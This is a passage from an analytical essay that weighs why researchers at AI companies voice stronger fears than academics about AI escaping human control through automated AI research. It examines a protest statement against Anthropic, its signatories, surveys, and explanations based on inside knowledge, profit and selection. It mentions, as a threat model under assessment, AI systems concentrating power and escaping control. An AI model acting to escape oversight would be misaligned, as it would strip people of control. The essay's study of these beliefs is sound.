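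The text also leaves open whether the danger is real. Its first sentence attributes to Anthropic the warning that AI could concentrate power and escape human control. People can therefore sign because they share that fear and think Anthropic is reckless, or because they consider the fear hype that Anthropic exploits. Both groups signed, including Dan Hendrycks, who organised the 2023 extinction statement, and Émile Torres, who co-wrote the TESCREAL critique. Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer ESPAI's questions, also signed.

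The clearest example is Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. Two months before he signed, he published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (Marcus, 2026), which told readers not to worry about that scenario. He thought "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made AI's real harms worse. But he defended Coxon against personal attacks and considered him well placed to describe what people at the two companies were thinking.

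The psychologist Steven Pinker is the first name on the list. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he rejected the fear of an AI takeover, arguing that it confuses intelligence with motivation. His signature does not show that he has changed his mind, because he could still hold that opinion and object to a company that uses the fear to win influence.

Some of the statement's supporters went much further than its text. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the physicist Anthony Aguirre claimed that "most experts" expect people to lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. The surveys do not establish this. Most of Field's interviewees considered automating AI research a grave risk, but someone can hold that view without expecting people to lose control, and a sample of 25 is too small to represent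 the field.

### Do companies know more?

Interviewees offered three explanations for the gap, and each is also a way to interpret the warnings of 2026. The first is that company researchers have seen more of AI's rapid progress firsthand. One interviewee described "first-person experience of how fast things have gone" and remembered earlier arguments against expecting rapid progress that turned out to be false.

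Companies have evidence that academics lack. They use new models in their own research before releasing them, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that much of the data needed to assess an intelligence explosion exists only inside companies. This gap may grow, since half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed whether companies would release their best AI research models expected them to stay internal, and only four expected a public release.

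Company researchers' expectations of rapid progress have also held up well. One interviewee planned on METR's time horizon doubling every four months and thought a horizon of 40 hours might be five doublings away. That implies a starting horizon of a little over an hour, rising to roughly 14 hours by November 2026. METR measured up to 27 hours that month, although on newer tasks. But METR publishes its measurements, so an academic could have made the same forecast without inside access.

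Someone can also know how fast AI is improving without knowing whether people will keep control of it. If inside knowledge made researchers much more afraid of extinction, ESPAI and the UCL survey should have shown some difference between researchers in industry and those in universities, but neither did. This evidence is limited because both surveys included many industry researchers who had never worked at a frontier company, and both preceded the recent automation of AI research.

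### Do they profit from seeming powerful?

Sceptics have a simpler explanation, which is that a product sounds more impressive when its makers fear it. In September 2026, Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios, and OpenAI was preparing its own. This timing made it easy to dismiss Hubinger's warning as marketing.

The incentive is real, but it explains some of the warnings poorly. According to 凤凰网, Coxon left about two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest and said he no longer had a reason to inflate the company's value. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, a statement unlikely to reassure investors. Field's interviewees spoke anonymously, yet the company researchers still described the automation of AI research as a serious subject at work. A company can still benefit from its employees'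 sincere fears, so their sincerity does not rule out executives using those fears for marketing.

Academics have incentives too, because they depend on reviewers and funding bodies. If these punish speculation, academics have a reason to sound more sceptical than they are. The interviews include some testimony of this, but they don't measure how many academics hide their views.

### Are company staff selected for belief?

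People who expect powerful AI to arrive soon have more reason to join a company trying to build it. Interviewees at the companies said "deep believers" often leave academia for such jobs. Anthropic may especially attract them, because it has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading companies.

The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* fit this explanation. In July, 47% of them came from Anthropic and 17% from Google, although Google is far larger and also trains frontier models. Access to advanced systems alone would not obviously produce this difference. Selection might explain it, but so might enthusiasm for the statement among Anthropic's leaders or a greater willingness among its staff to sign public statements.

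Selection cannot explain everyone's views, because some people changed their minds after they were hired. According to a Chinese news report by 董, *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton wrote on 3 October that many frontier researchers had only recently come to believe that an intelligence explosion could happen soon. Hinton shares that belief and gave no figures, but new evidence or colleagues' influence would explain such a change more easily than hiring would.

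A study could separate these explanations by asking doctoral students for their estimates before they take their first jobs and again a year later. If those who go to AI companies are already more worried at the start, selection contributes to the difference. If they become more worried than classmates who stay in universities, the cause is something they encounter at the companies, whether that is unreleased models, financial interest or their colleagues' opinions.
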